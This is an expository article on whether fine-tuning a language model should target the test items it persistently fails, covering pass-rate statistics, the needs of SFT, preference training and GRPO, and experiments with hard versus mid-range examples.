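# Should fine-tuning target the tests a model keeps failing?

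## What a repeated failure is, and how it can be used in training

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to adapt the model to a particular purpose or to fix its faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specifications. The failures found in each round of testing are a natural basis for planning the next round of training.

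Suppose a team runs its model five times on each of 500 test questions, and the model fails 40 of them every time. The team can do only one round of fine-tuning. Whether it should train on those 40 questions depends on what kind of failures these are, how the chosen training method can use them, and what the team hopes to gain.

Each of the 500 questions or tasks is an item. The grader is whatever decides whether the model passes an item, and may be a reference answer, a set of unit tests for code, a person or another model. A failed item is one on which the grader marked the model's output wrong or unacceptable. We learn little from a single failure, because a language model's choice of words is partly random and it may answer the same question differently the next time. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends several trials of each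 task. An item's pass rate, written p, is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. A persistent failure is an item the model fails on every or nearly every attempt, and a mid-range item is one it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

A held-out test is one that the developers don't use for training or for choosing training data. The second condition is easy to break. If the team chooses training material by looking at the 500 results, those 500 items are no longer a held-out test, even if none of them enters the training set.

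A pass rate also depends on the model and the test conditions, not only on the item. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) kept the model and the mathematics problems fixed and raised only the permitted length of an answer, from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). The share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, found something similar with tools. The model Qwen3.6-Plus failed two office tasks on all five attempts when it had to find files and write its results inside a software environment. When the researchers put the rules and data directly into a conversation, and shortened one of the tasks, it succeeded in all 20 conversations. A model that keeps failing a test under one set of conditions may therefore pass it under another, and changing the conditions sometimes takes fewer resources than training.

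### How little a few attempts reveal

Five failures in a row look damning, but they leave the true pass rate wide open. If the model passes an item with probability p and the attempts are independent, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The highest pass rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^k = 0.05 and solving for p gives

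p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For five attempts the limit is 45%. The last column of the table shows how often an item with a true pass rate of 10% would fail every attempt and so end up on the list.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible pass rate | Chance that an item with p = 10% fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 2.3% | under 0.001% |

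These are upper limits, and the true pass rate for most items with no pass in five attempts is probably well below 45%. Other formulas give slightly different limits, such as the 43% for five failures from the one Tian and colleagues use. All of them assume that attempts are independent. Anthropic's guide points out that a shared fault, such as a test machine with too little memory, can make many attempts fail at once, in which case 64 failures may provide hardly more information than one.

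A model can solve problems it has repeatedly failed, even without further training. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. They then drew new batches of 128 attempts per problem from the same model, without further training. On average, the model solved about 19.5% of the problems at least once per batch. A team that had fine-tuned the model between the two measurements could easily have credited the training with that gain.

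In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts per problem it takes for two independent measurements to yield the same list of hard problems. They tested a small model on 1,023 competition problems and called a problem hard if its pass rate was 10% or less. They measured agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. They estimated agreement at 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 attempts, and they projected that 0.90 would take 242. These figures depend on how many problems lie close to the threshold, so they will differ on another test, but a list built from five attempts is clearly only approximate.

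Noise in a list of repeated failures may matter less for training than for diagnosis. Chakma and colleagues trained models on two versions of their data, filtered by rules that discarded very different amounts of usable material. The models' results on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to resolve a difference of that size, so it does not prove that the choice of filter is harmless, but it suggests that a noisy list can still be useful.

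The team with 40 failures can test only those items again, 64 times each, to separate items the model passes one time in ten from items it almost never passes. This takes 2,560 attempts, about as many as the first run, while testing all 500 items 64 times would take 32,000. According to Anthropic's guide, when one of the strongest models never passes an item in 100 attempts, this is most often a sign of a broken test, one whose wording, environment or grader is defective.

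### What each training method needs from a failed item

Three families of methods dominate fine-tuning. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment, using a program to check the result. These methods require quite different things from a failed item.

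In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, so a failed item is useful only with a correct answer from a person, a stronger model or an existing solution. For a problem that takes reasoning, the answer usually has to include the working, since a bare "14" doesn't show how to reach it. SFT can use an item with a pass rate of zero as readily as any other, but this doesn't guarantee that the model learns the method rather than just the answer.

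Preference training needs a pair of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, as triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Failed attempts can serve as the rejected answers, so 40 items failed five times each provide 200 of them. The preferred answers have to come from elsewhere, unless two failed answers to the same question differ enough in quality for a judge to rank them. Preference training suits cases where nobody can write down a single right response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives safety, politeness and tone as examples, and notes that annotators can compare several outputs without having to write a perfect one.

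In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries an item several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This saves a lot of work because nobody has to write out a solution, but at least one attempt has to succeed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common RLVR method in the research discussed here, scores each attempt against the others at the same item, so it has nothing to reinforce when they all fail. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the manual for a service that the company is now winding down, states that this kind of training cannot raise a model's success rate at a task if that rate is 0%.

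*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and found 147, about 7%, with no success in 64 attempts. The paper treats such problems as almost certain to yield eight failures whenever training draws a group of eight. That is probably right for most of them, but a problem with a pass rate of 4.6%, the top of the range compatible with 64 failures, would produce at least one success in about three groups out of ten. We can't tell from the list of failures which problems the model never passes and which it passes too rarely for us to have noticed, and RLVR can use only the second kind.

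### Three practices under one name

"Training on the failures" can mean at least three things. Suppose a test item asks how many days lie between 20 February and 5 March 2028, and the model keeps answering 13. The correct answer is 14, because 2028 is a leap year.

The developers can train on the failed item itself by adding the question and its answer to the training set. They can train on close variants, such as questions with other dates on either side of a leap-year February, or the same question reworded. Or they can train on new material that addresses the weakness the failure reveals. This material might cover the rule for leap years (2100 will not be one), the lengths of the months, and counting across the end of a year.

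A better score after training means something different in each case. If the team trained on the item itself, the model may only have memorized "14". If the team trained on variants, success on fresh dates is better evidence, but the model may have learned a narrow habit, such as adding a day whenever February appears. A correct answer to the original item is least likely to come from memory if the team trained on new material and kept that item out of the training set.

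That last practice is also the most demanding for developers, because they have to identify the weakness correctly. A model might answer 13 because it forgot the leap day or because it miscounts the ends of intervals, and a lesson on leap years would not fix the miscounting. Developers can rarely tell which it is from one failed item.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends something close to the third practice. If a model is still weak at some aspect of a task, developers should add examples that show it how to do that aspect correctly. The guide also warns about balance. If 60% of the replies in the training data are refusals, but only 5% should be refusals when the model is in use, the model will refuse far too often. A training set made up entirely of leap years could skew a model in a similar way.

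### What "best" can mean

People who disagree about what to train on are sometimes measuring different things. One measure is the gain per example, which matters when experts have to write or check every answer. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) use this measure in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They select one tenth of the available problems by each rule, train for the same number of steps, and compare accuracy on a separate test.

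The same selection rules can rank differently when compared by gain per unit of compute, because finding the hard items takes compute. Pikus and colleagues estimated pass rates from five attempts at each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. That took more than 37,000 attempts before training began, whereas choosing a tenth of the problems at random would have taken none.

The team might also judge by the same 500-item test, which unfairly favors training on the failed items. If the model memorizes all 40 answers and changes in no other way, its score rises by eight percentage points, and the team cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has really improved. Tian and colleagues conclude that a task cannot serve both as training data and as an uncontaminated test item. OpenAI's *Model optimization* also recommends test data that represent real-world inputs, since even an uncontaminated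 test can differ from what users ask.

Most developers ultimately want the model to improve in use, and whether it does depends on how people use it. Anthropic's guide distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from the chance that all k succeed. If training raises an item's pass rate from zero to 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from zero to 65%. That is a large gain for a programmer who can run every candidate through a set of tests, but a customer who asks once still gets a wrong answer nine times out of ten.

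### Five views of what to train on

Some researchers would have the team train on the 40 persistent failures, or on the hardest items it can find, because the model has the most left to learn there. Others would leave out whatever the model never passes and spend the budget on mid-range items, where the model's own attempts include both successes to reinforce and failures to contrast with them. Advocates of a representative sample care about coverage, meaning how well the training set reflects the whole range of inputs the model should handle, and would not let one test's failures determine what goes into it. A fourth group would read the 40 failures together, write a weakness profile (a written list of the abilities the model lacks), and create new problems to match. In safety training, some developers treat a failed test as a symptom and try to teach the missing principle, leaving the test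 itself out of the training data.

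## The case for training on what the model fails

Suppose the team's model gets 300 of its 500 items right on all five attempts. Advocates of training on failures would leave those 300 alone, because the model has little left to learn from them. Training examples cost money to write and check, and training on them takes compute, so a team that can afford only a few hundred should use them on what the model gets wrong.

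Supervised fine-tuning changes a model more when it trains on examples the model fails. Training reduces the loss, which for a one-word answer is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The push toward that word is proportional to 1 − q. If q is 99%, the loss is 0.01 and training barely changes the model, whereas if q is 1%, the loss is 4.6 and the push is 99 times as strong.

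The argument has a moderate form, which gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong, and a strict form, which trains only on those examples. Historically, most versions of the argument have been moderate.

### Three decades of learning from errors

A face detector has to reject an enormous number of image patches that contain no face, and most of them are easy to reject. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the usual remedy, now called hard negative mining, to work by Sung and Poggio in the mid-1990s. Developers start with all the faces and a small random set of background patches, train the detector, run it on more images, add its false alarms to the training set and train again.

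AdaBoost, an algorithm from 1995, does something similar with weights. Its inventors explain it in Freund and Schapire (1999), *A Short Introduction to Boosting*. AdaBoost builds a classifier out of many crude rules, which it trains one at a time. After each round it raises the weight of the examples that the latest rule got wrong, so that the next rule has to attend to them. If the rule's weighted error rate is ε, the algorithm computes

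α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and that of every other example by e^(−α), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If a rule misclassifies three of ten equally weighted examples, the error rate ε is 0.3 and α is about 0.42. After rescaling, each misclassified example has a weight of 0.167 and each of the others has a weight of 0.071. The misclassified examples now have exactly half the total weight, as they do after every round, whatever the error rate.

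The finished classifier takes a vote among all the rules, weighting each by its α. A late rule that specializes in hard examples therefore doesn't erase the earlier rules that handle the easy ones. A fine-tuned language model lacks this protection, because each round of training changes the same parameters. Freund and Schapire proved that AdaBoost's error on the training set falls exponentially if every rule beats chance by some fixed margin on the reweighted examples, so the guarantee requires a learner that can make some progress on what it got wrong. They also caution that boosting seems especially susceptible to noise.

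Shrivastava and colleagues adapted hard example mining to neural networks that train on a couple of images at a time. Their network computes the loss on every candidate region in two images, about 4,000 regions, and removes those that largely overlap a region with a higher loss, so that one difficult spot doesn't count many times. It then trains on only the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. With one network, this raised mean average precision, the standard score for object detectors, by 2.4 percentage points over the rule of thumb it replaced. The selection changes at every step. As the network learns a region, the loss there falls and the region is no longer selected, while the loss on any neglected kind of object rises until the network selects it again.

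Errors can also reveal a whole class of inputs that a model handles badly. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background, but it fails on waterbirds photographed on land. Liu and colleagues train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second model on the full training set with those examples repeated many times. Across four datasets, accuracy on the group handled worst rose by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. That may be a good trade, but it shows that focusing on errors can lower accuracy on other inputs.

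Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, apply the idea to fine-tuning language models when data are scarce. They fine-tune a student model on a small set of examples and test it on those same examples. For each example the student gets wrong, a teacher model writes a new one on the same concept. The researchers add the new examples to the training set and fine-tune the student again from its original state. They repeat this ten times.

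With 100 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B reached 1.6% accuracy and LLM2LLM reached 23.7%. Much of that gain comes from having more data, so it is fairer to compare LLM2LLM with methods that add a similar number of examples without targeting errors. Rephrasing all the examples gave 18.1%, and adding 471 more real problems gave 19.9%, so targeting errors seems to add about four to six points on GSM8K. But on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, LLM2LLM reached only 78.8%, while adding real examples reached 89.2%.

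Lee and colleagues also got better results by repeatedly updating the list of errors. When the teacher wrote a similar number of GSM8K problems all at once from a single list, accuracy was only 16.3%. In the same year, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, trained a separate model to write questions that the target model would fail, instead of relying on an existing list.

Most of these methods keep the examples that the model already gets right. AdaBoost lowers their weight, Liu and colleagues include them once, and Lee and colleagues add new examples to the original set. Online hard example mining ignores easy regions, but only for one step at a time. Dropping easy examples throughout training is a bolder proposal.

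### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues tested that proposal with GRPO on two pools of problems, GSM8K and Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which the model must follow objects through a series of swaps. Before training, the model attempted each GSM8K problem five times and each Tracking Shuffled Objects problem ten times. From each pool, the researchers took the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth from the middle and a random tenth. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for 1,000 steps, with eight attempts at one problem per step.

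For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, the gains on GSM8K were as follows.

| Tenth of the pool | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Shortfall from hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 34.2 | – |
| Random | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 7.5 |
| Easiest | 3.5 | 30.7 |

Pikus and colleagues explain the ranking by the "learnable percentage", the share of training problems on which the model's attempts still include both successes and failures. GRPO needs this mixture to learn. The model soon succeeds on all eight attempts at an easy problem and stops learning from it. A hard problem may begin with an occasional success and stay mixed for much of the training, so on their account it remains useful for longer.

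In a further experiment, the researchers compared training on the problems with a pass rate below 25%, an equal number of problems above 25%, all the problems above 25%, and the full set. The table shows the accuracy on separate test problems.

| Task and model | Problems below 25% | Those problems only | Same number above 25% | All above 25% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 343 | 92% | 78% | 80% | 85% |
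| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 409 | 84% | 68% | 70% | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 371 | 86% | 71% | 72% | 85% |
| Shuffled objects, Phi-4 | 17 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-4B | 37 | 73% | 67% | 64% | 66% |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-8B | 13 | 81% | 75% | 83% | 84% |

The GSM8K results are strong. Training on problems with low pass rates beat training on an equal number of other problems by 14 to 16 points, and it also beat training on the full set of 1,000. Every run had 1,000 steps, so each easy problem in the full set took a step that could have gone to a hard one. That could explain the second result even if easy problems do no harm. The evidence from shuffled objects is weaker. Qwen3-8B had only 13 problems below the pass-rate cutoff and would have seen each about 77 times over 1,000 steps. It did slightly worse after training on those than after training on the 112 problems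 above the cutoff.

The gain from selecting the hardest problems should be measured against a random sample, since few teams would deliberately train on the easiest tenth. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a random sample came within five points of the hardest tenth. One likely reason is that a random sample of this pool already contains many hard problems. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B passed 409 of the 1,000 GSM8K problems less than a quarter of the time. If those 1,000 are typical, a random tenth of the 7,473 training problems would include about 300 such problems. Random selection also doesn't require estimating pass rates.

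In their abstract, Pikus and colleagues report gains of up to 47% from hard examples, against 3% to 15% from easy ones. The 47% is the best result across several models and tasks, and it measures improvement over the untrained model, not the advantage of hard examples over random ones. It also can't be Qwen3-4B's 34.2-point gain expressed as a relative gain, because the model would have had to start at about 73% and finish at 107%. The 3% for easy examples looks like the 3.5 points in the table, which suggests that the abstract's percentages are percentage points and that the 47 comes from another combination of model and task.

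Pikus and colleagues also report that only the models trained on hard examples made meaningful gains on problems from AIME 2025, a competition much harder than GSM8K. If true, this would matter more than the GSM8K scores, because it would mean that the models had learned something more general. But the test had only 15 questions. A score of 40.0% is six correct answers and 33.3% is five, so much of the result depends on one question. The researchers also note that the preference for hard examples appears in reasoning tasks but not in tasks that test knowledge.

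"Hard" problems in these experiments also include some that the model sometimes solves. A problem solved once in five attempts has an estimated pass rate of 20%, which is below the 25% cutoff. Attempts at hard problems continued to include both successes and failures during training, so the model must have been able to solve many of them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the 40 items that our team's model has never passed.

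### Hard examples in translation

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's occasional successes, and a well-controlled experiment supports using it on what the model fails. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) wanted a translation model to follow a glossary. For example, Spanish developers say "pull request", and a client may want a translator to keep the English term even though a Spanish equivalent exists. Training data for this skill consist of texts, glossaries and translations that use the prescribed terms.

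Liao and Melero noticed that about half the sentences in this material are redundant because the model would have chosen the prescribed terms without seeing the glossary. Training on them can't teach it to consult one. Their filter has the previous version of the model translate each sentence with no glossary. They discard the sentence as easy if every required term appears and keep it as hard if any is missing.

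To test the filter, they trained the same base model six times, changing only the share of hard sentences among 76,000 terminology examples. They measured term accuracy on translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian. Term accuracy is the proportion of 1,589 required terms that the model translated as prescribed.

| Share of hard examples | Term accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
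| 50% | 86.3% |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 88.5% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 89.9% |

The 11.2-point rise from top to bottom is large, and the amount of data was the same throughout. The model also applied what it had learned to new language pairs. None of the three test directions appeared in the terminology examples. Russian didn't appear in them at all, yet it showed the largest gain, 15.7 points. General translation quality, which Liao and Melero measured by overlap with reference translations, stayed about the same.

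As with GSM8K, though, the gap between hard data and a random sample is much smaller. Liao and Melero report a 1.3-point advantage for pure hard data and call it statistically significant. Their calculation accounts for the choice of test sentences but not for chance differences between training runs. Those differences may be about as large as the advantage itself, because the random sample and the 50% mixture finished 2.2 points apart with nearly the same share of hard examples. The safer reading is that a training set needs a good supply of hard examples, and a quarter was enough for 71% of the full effect.

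The all-easy set is also an unusually poor baseline. It gives the model thousands of glossaries that it could have ignored without doing any worse, which comes close to training it to ignore them. The "100% hard" model trained on its 76,000 terminology examples alongside about 682,000 examples of general translation, editing and related tasks, so the selected failures made up only a tenth of its training set.

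Another difference from the team's situation is that the filter withholds the glossary, so it finds sentences where the model's default translation differs from what the client asked for. These are not necessarily failures on the real task, since the model might already have translated some of them correctly with the glossary in front of it. Liao and Melero suggest that the same filter could help with style guides and lists of words to leave untranslated, where most ordinary examples would also match what the model does by default. This is a good argument for selecting errors when the aim is to change a default, but a weaker one when the model lacks an ability.

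### Errors and similar cases

A short list of errors may be too narrow to train on by itself, so in *APT*, Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025) add similar cases. They start with a model already fine-tuned on mathematics, coding and general instructions, and have it answer the questions in its own training data. A second model scores each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The researchers then build preference pairs, with a low-scoring answer as the rejected response and the dataset's correct answer as the preferred one. For each group of errors on a topic, they retrieve an equal number of similar questions from a large pool and make pairs from those too. They train on the pairs with direct preference optimization, plus a term that rewards imitation of the correct answer, and repeat the cycle.

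On Llama-2-7B, the full method raised the mathematics score from 34.1 to 39.2, coding from 25.0 to 28.4 and instruction following from 19.1 to 25.0. The average score on a separate group of general ability tests stayed at about 59. Results on the newer Mistral-7B were similar, with gains of 3.6 to 6.0 points. Tests of the method with some of its parts removed are more informative.

| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following |
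|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.1 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| No selection of errors, repeated rounds | 35.9 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Errors only | 36.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Errors and similar cases | 38.1 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
| Full method, repeated rounds | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |

Training on the errors alone worked about as well as training without any selection. This is useful because the errors are only a fraction of the data, but it doesn't show that they are better training data. Adding similar cases raised scores in mathematics and coding by just under two points. But when Rao and colleagues retrieved two or three times as many similar cases as errors, scores fell in all three areas, most of all in instruction following.

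The training method also affected the result. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same errors and similar cases lowered the mathematics score from 34.1 to 32.6 and the instruction-following score from 19.1 to 18.0, although it raised the coding score to 28.1. Some of APT's benefit must therefore come from showing the model its own wrong answer beside the right one. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe earlier findings on the difficulty of preference data as contradictory, with some studies favoring easy pairs, in which the preferred answer is much better than the rejected one, and others favoring pairs in which the two answers are close in quality.

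*CheXPO-v2* (2025) extends the method of training on errors and similar examples beyond text, to a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. It tests the model on less than 5% of the training data, balanced across question types, and picks out the cases the model handles with low confidence. It then retrieves similar cases from the remaining data and uses the combined set for GRPO. Testing a small sample first limits the work of finding errors, which was a drawback of the GSM8K experiment.

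### Correct answers and solvable problems

All these successes relied on correct answers that the developers already had. GSM8K comes with an answer to every problem, Liao and Melero had translations containing the prescribed terms, and Rao and colleagues took their preferred answers from existing datasets. In the older work on birds and faces, every photograph had a label. Finding errors in such a pool only requires having the model attempt the items. A team whose failures come from users' requests, or from a test with no worked solutions, has to pay for the answers first, and hard items are often the most expensive to answer well.

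The hard items were also solvable. Training soon produced some correct answers to the school mathematics problems, and a model that can translate medical text can surely copy a term from a glossary. *Projected Distillation* (2026) selects more severe failures. It keeps only problems that a model gets wrong on all 16 attempts, and trains on correct solutions to them. Each model has its own list. The list for Qwen3-8B has 1,991 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, but only 122 from GSM8K.

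Hard items can make poor training data when a model is trained with GRPO and has no solutions to imitate. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the average scores of three mathematics models dropped by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points when the researchers trained them only on the hard group. The researchers attribute the drops to weak or misleading signals from problems the models never solved.

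## The case for training on what the model sometimes passes

If the model passes 300 of the team's 500 items on all five attempts and fails 40 on all five, it passes the other 160 only some of the time. Many developers who use GRPO would rather train on problems like those 160 than on problems like the 40, because GRPO needs both successes and failures to learn from.

### From rewards to a training signal

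Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, and the grader gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. GRPO converts the reward r of each attempt into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

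If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The numerator is then 0 for every attempt, so the group gives no direction for updating the model. (The standard deviation is also 0, so software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same thing happens if all eight attempts pass, because every reward and the mean are then 1. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the eight attempts, though the developers still paid to run them.

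The pass rate p determines how often this happens. The reward for a single attempt has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. A group of G independent attempts consists entirely of successes with probability p^G and entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group is mixed is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

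The table gives the results for groups of eight. Its last column shows how fast the model improves on a problem relative to one it passes half the time, using a formula derived below.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group | Relative speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 83% | 51% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 100% |
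| 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A problem with a pass rate of 1% produces a mixed group about once in 13 tries. At 10%, more than half the groups are mixed, and between 20% and 80%, more than four in five are. If we only cared about getting mixed groups, a pass rate of 30% would be almost as good as 50%.

### Where improvement is fastest

Counting mixed groups leaves out how much the model gains from each one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate this for a simplified version of GRPO. They track the log-odds of success, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A success occurs with probability p and moves z by its advantage times (1 − p). A failure occurs with probability 1 − p and moves z by its advantage times −p. On average, then, the change in z is proportional to

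p(1 − p) × (advantage of a success − advantage of a failure).

The rewards for a success and a failure differ by 1, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the difference in brackets is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That makes the change in z proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

change in p ∝ [p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

The model improves fastest when it passes a test half the time. At a 10% pass rate it improves about a fifth as fast, and at 1% less than a hundredth as fast. Training reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rare, but this only partly makes up for their rarity.

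A pass rate of one half is best for a single update, but a lower one can be just as good over a long run, because the pass rate changes as training proceeds. Rad and colleagues also solve the equation for p over time, and find that a problem takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. A problem that starts at 10% therefore gains 80 points on its way to 90%, at the same average speed as one that starts at 50% and gains 40. Starting much lower slows progress, since a problem at 1% takes almost four times as long to reach 50% as one at 10%.

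The result holds only if the updates are small and each group consists of fresh attempts by the current model. The formula describes the average update, while real groups of eight vary by luck. It also ignores any effect that practice on one problem has on others, so it describes how quickly the model improves on the problem it is practicing, whereas the team wants it to improve on problems it has never seen. The peak at one half has some experimental support. Rad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bae and colleagues, who found that problems with a pass rate of about 50% were the most learnable.

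Rad and colleagues use J to measure the quality of a grader that makes mistakes. J is the share of correct attempts the grader accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. If J is positive, training still improves the model, but more slowly. If the grader errs more often on one kind of attempt than on the other, the model no longer improves fastest at a pass rate of exactly 50%, but by their formula the shift is small. The peak moves to about 53% for a grader that accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones, and to about 56% for one that accepts 70% of the wrong ones.

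To test the effect of noise, researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and added errors to the grades in some runs. With correct grades, accuracy on separate problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8%. With a grader that accepted 20% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones, accuracy reached 18.6%. When the grader accepted wrong programs more often than correct ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%. These runs support the predictions about noise, but they don't test whether the model improves most by training on problems it passes about half the time.

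Grading noise is another reason for developers to be wary of very low pass rates. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers. On a problem the model solves half the time, about one in 21 rewarded attempts is wrong, but on a problem it solves 1% of the time, about five in six are. In the experiment, grading errors were random and independent, so no particular mistake was rewarded consistently. A real grader may accept the same bad shortcut every time, and training would then reinforce it.

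### Filtering by pass rate

The most direct way to apply the argument is to discard every group in which all attempts passed or all failed. Yu and colleagues do this in DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, with a method called dynamic sampling, which draws more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Generating the discarded attempts still takes compute. If a third of all groups are mixed, filling a batch of 128 takes about 384 groups. Prompt curriculum learning, another method from 2025, reduces this computation by training a second model to predict pass rates, so that developers can choose problems with pass rates near one half without first attempting them all.

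Other developers filter once, before reinforcement learning begins. In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether scientific drawings, such as circuit diagrams, are correct. The model judged each case eight times, and they kept 15,000 cases that it judged correctly between one and seven times. This filter keeps a case only when its group of eight is mixed, so the table above also shows what it removes. As intended, it removes 92% of cases with a pass rate of 1%, but it also removes 43% of those with a pass rate of 10%.

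Yes-or-no questions are also a problem because a model can pass them by guessing. Random guesses are right half the time, so such a question would survive the filter 99% of the time. GRPO would then reinforce the lucky guesses, even though the reasoning behind them is no better than the reasoning behind the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues partly guard against this by scoring the model's reasoning against a rubric in the first stage of reinforcement learning.

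A list of mid-range problems also goes out of date as the model improves. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra trained a small reasoning model in several stages. Between the major stages, the researchers remeasured pass rates with the current model and removed problems that had become too easy. The first stage used 84,604 problems with pass rates of at most 75%, most of them much lower. The next used 400 problem generators with adjustable difficulty. The researchers started each generator at a level the model passed about half the time, then raised the level whenever the pass rate exceeded 70% and lowered it only when every attempt in a group failed.

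These rules favor hard problems, and so does the way Washbourne and colleagues calculate the advantage. They divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one success in 16 attempts, that success gets an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO. If we repeat the earlier derivation with this change, improvement is fastest at a pass rate of one third. The best pass rate therefore depends partly on the algorithm, but in both versions a group with no successes gives no training signal.

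Washbourne and colleagues found that when training stalled, it was usually because the problems were too easy, because they were practically impossible within the allowed number and length of attempts, or because the grader or the data was faulty. Over the full course of reinforcement learning, the model's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 68.3% to 89.1%. But the researchers didn't train a version without the filtering, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from it.

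Filtering problems by the pass rate of a weak model can remove useful ones. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, describes filtering about 700,000 mathematics problems in two rounds. The developers first had an existing model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped those it never solved or solved too easily. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on what remained, then used this stronger model to grade the entire original set again. They explain that a single round with the weaker model would have misjudged difficult problems that were worth keeping.

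A stronger model can also help identify problems that nobody should train on. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the researchers measured the pass rates of a weak and a strong model over 16 attempts. They dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times. They also dropped problems that the strong model consistently failed, which were often ambiguous or mislabeled. For science questions, where grading is less reliable, they kept only those on which the strong model's pass rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's. A pass rate of zero for the weak model doesn't by itself rule out a problem, which can survive this filter if the strong model solves it.

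### Partial credit and adjustable problems

A group of eight wrong answers still gives a training signal if their rewards differ, which can happen when the grader awards partial credit. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, trained models to find the object in a photograph that would meet a person's need, such as a bucket for someone who wants to hold soapy water. The model draws a box around the object, and its reward rises with the overlap between its box and the correct one, so two wrong boxes can receive different rewards.

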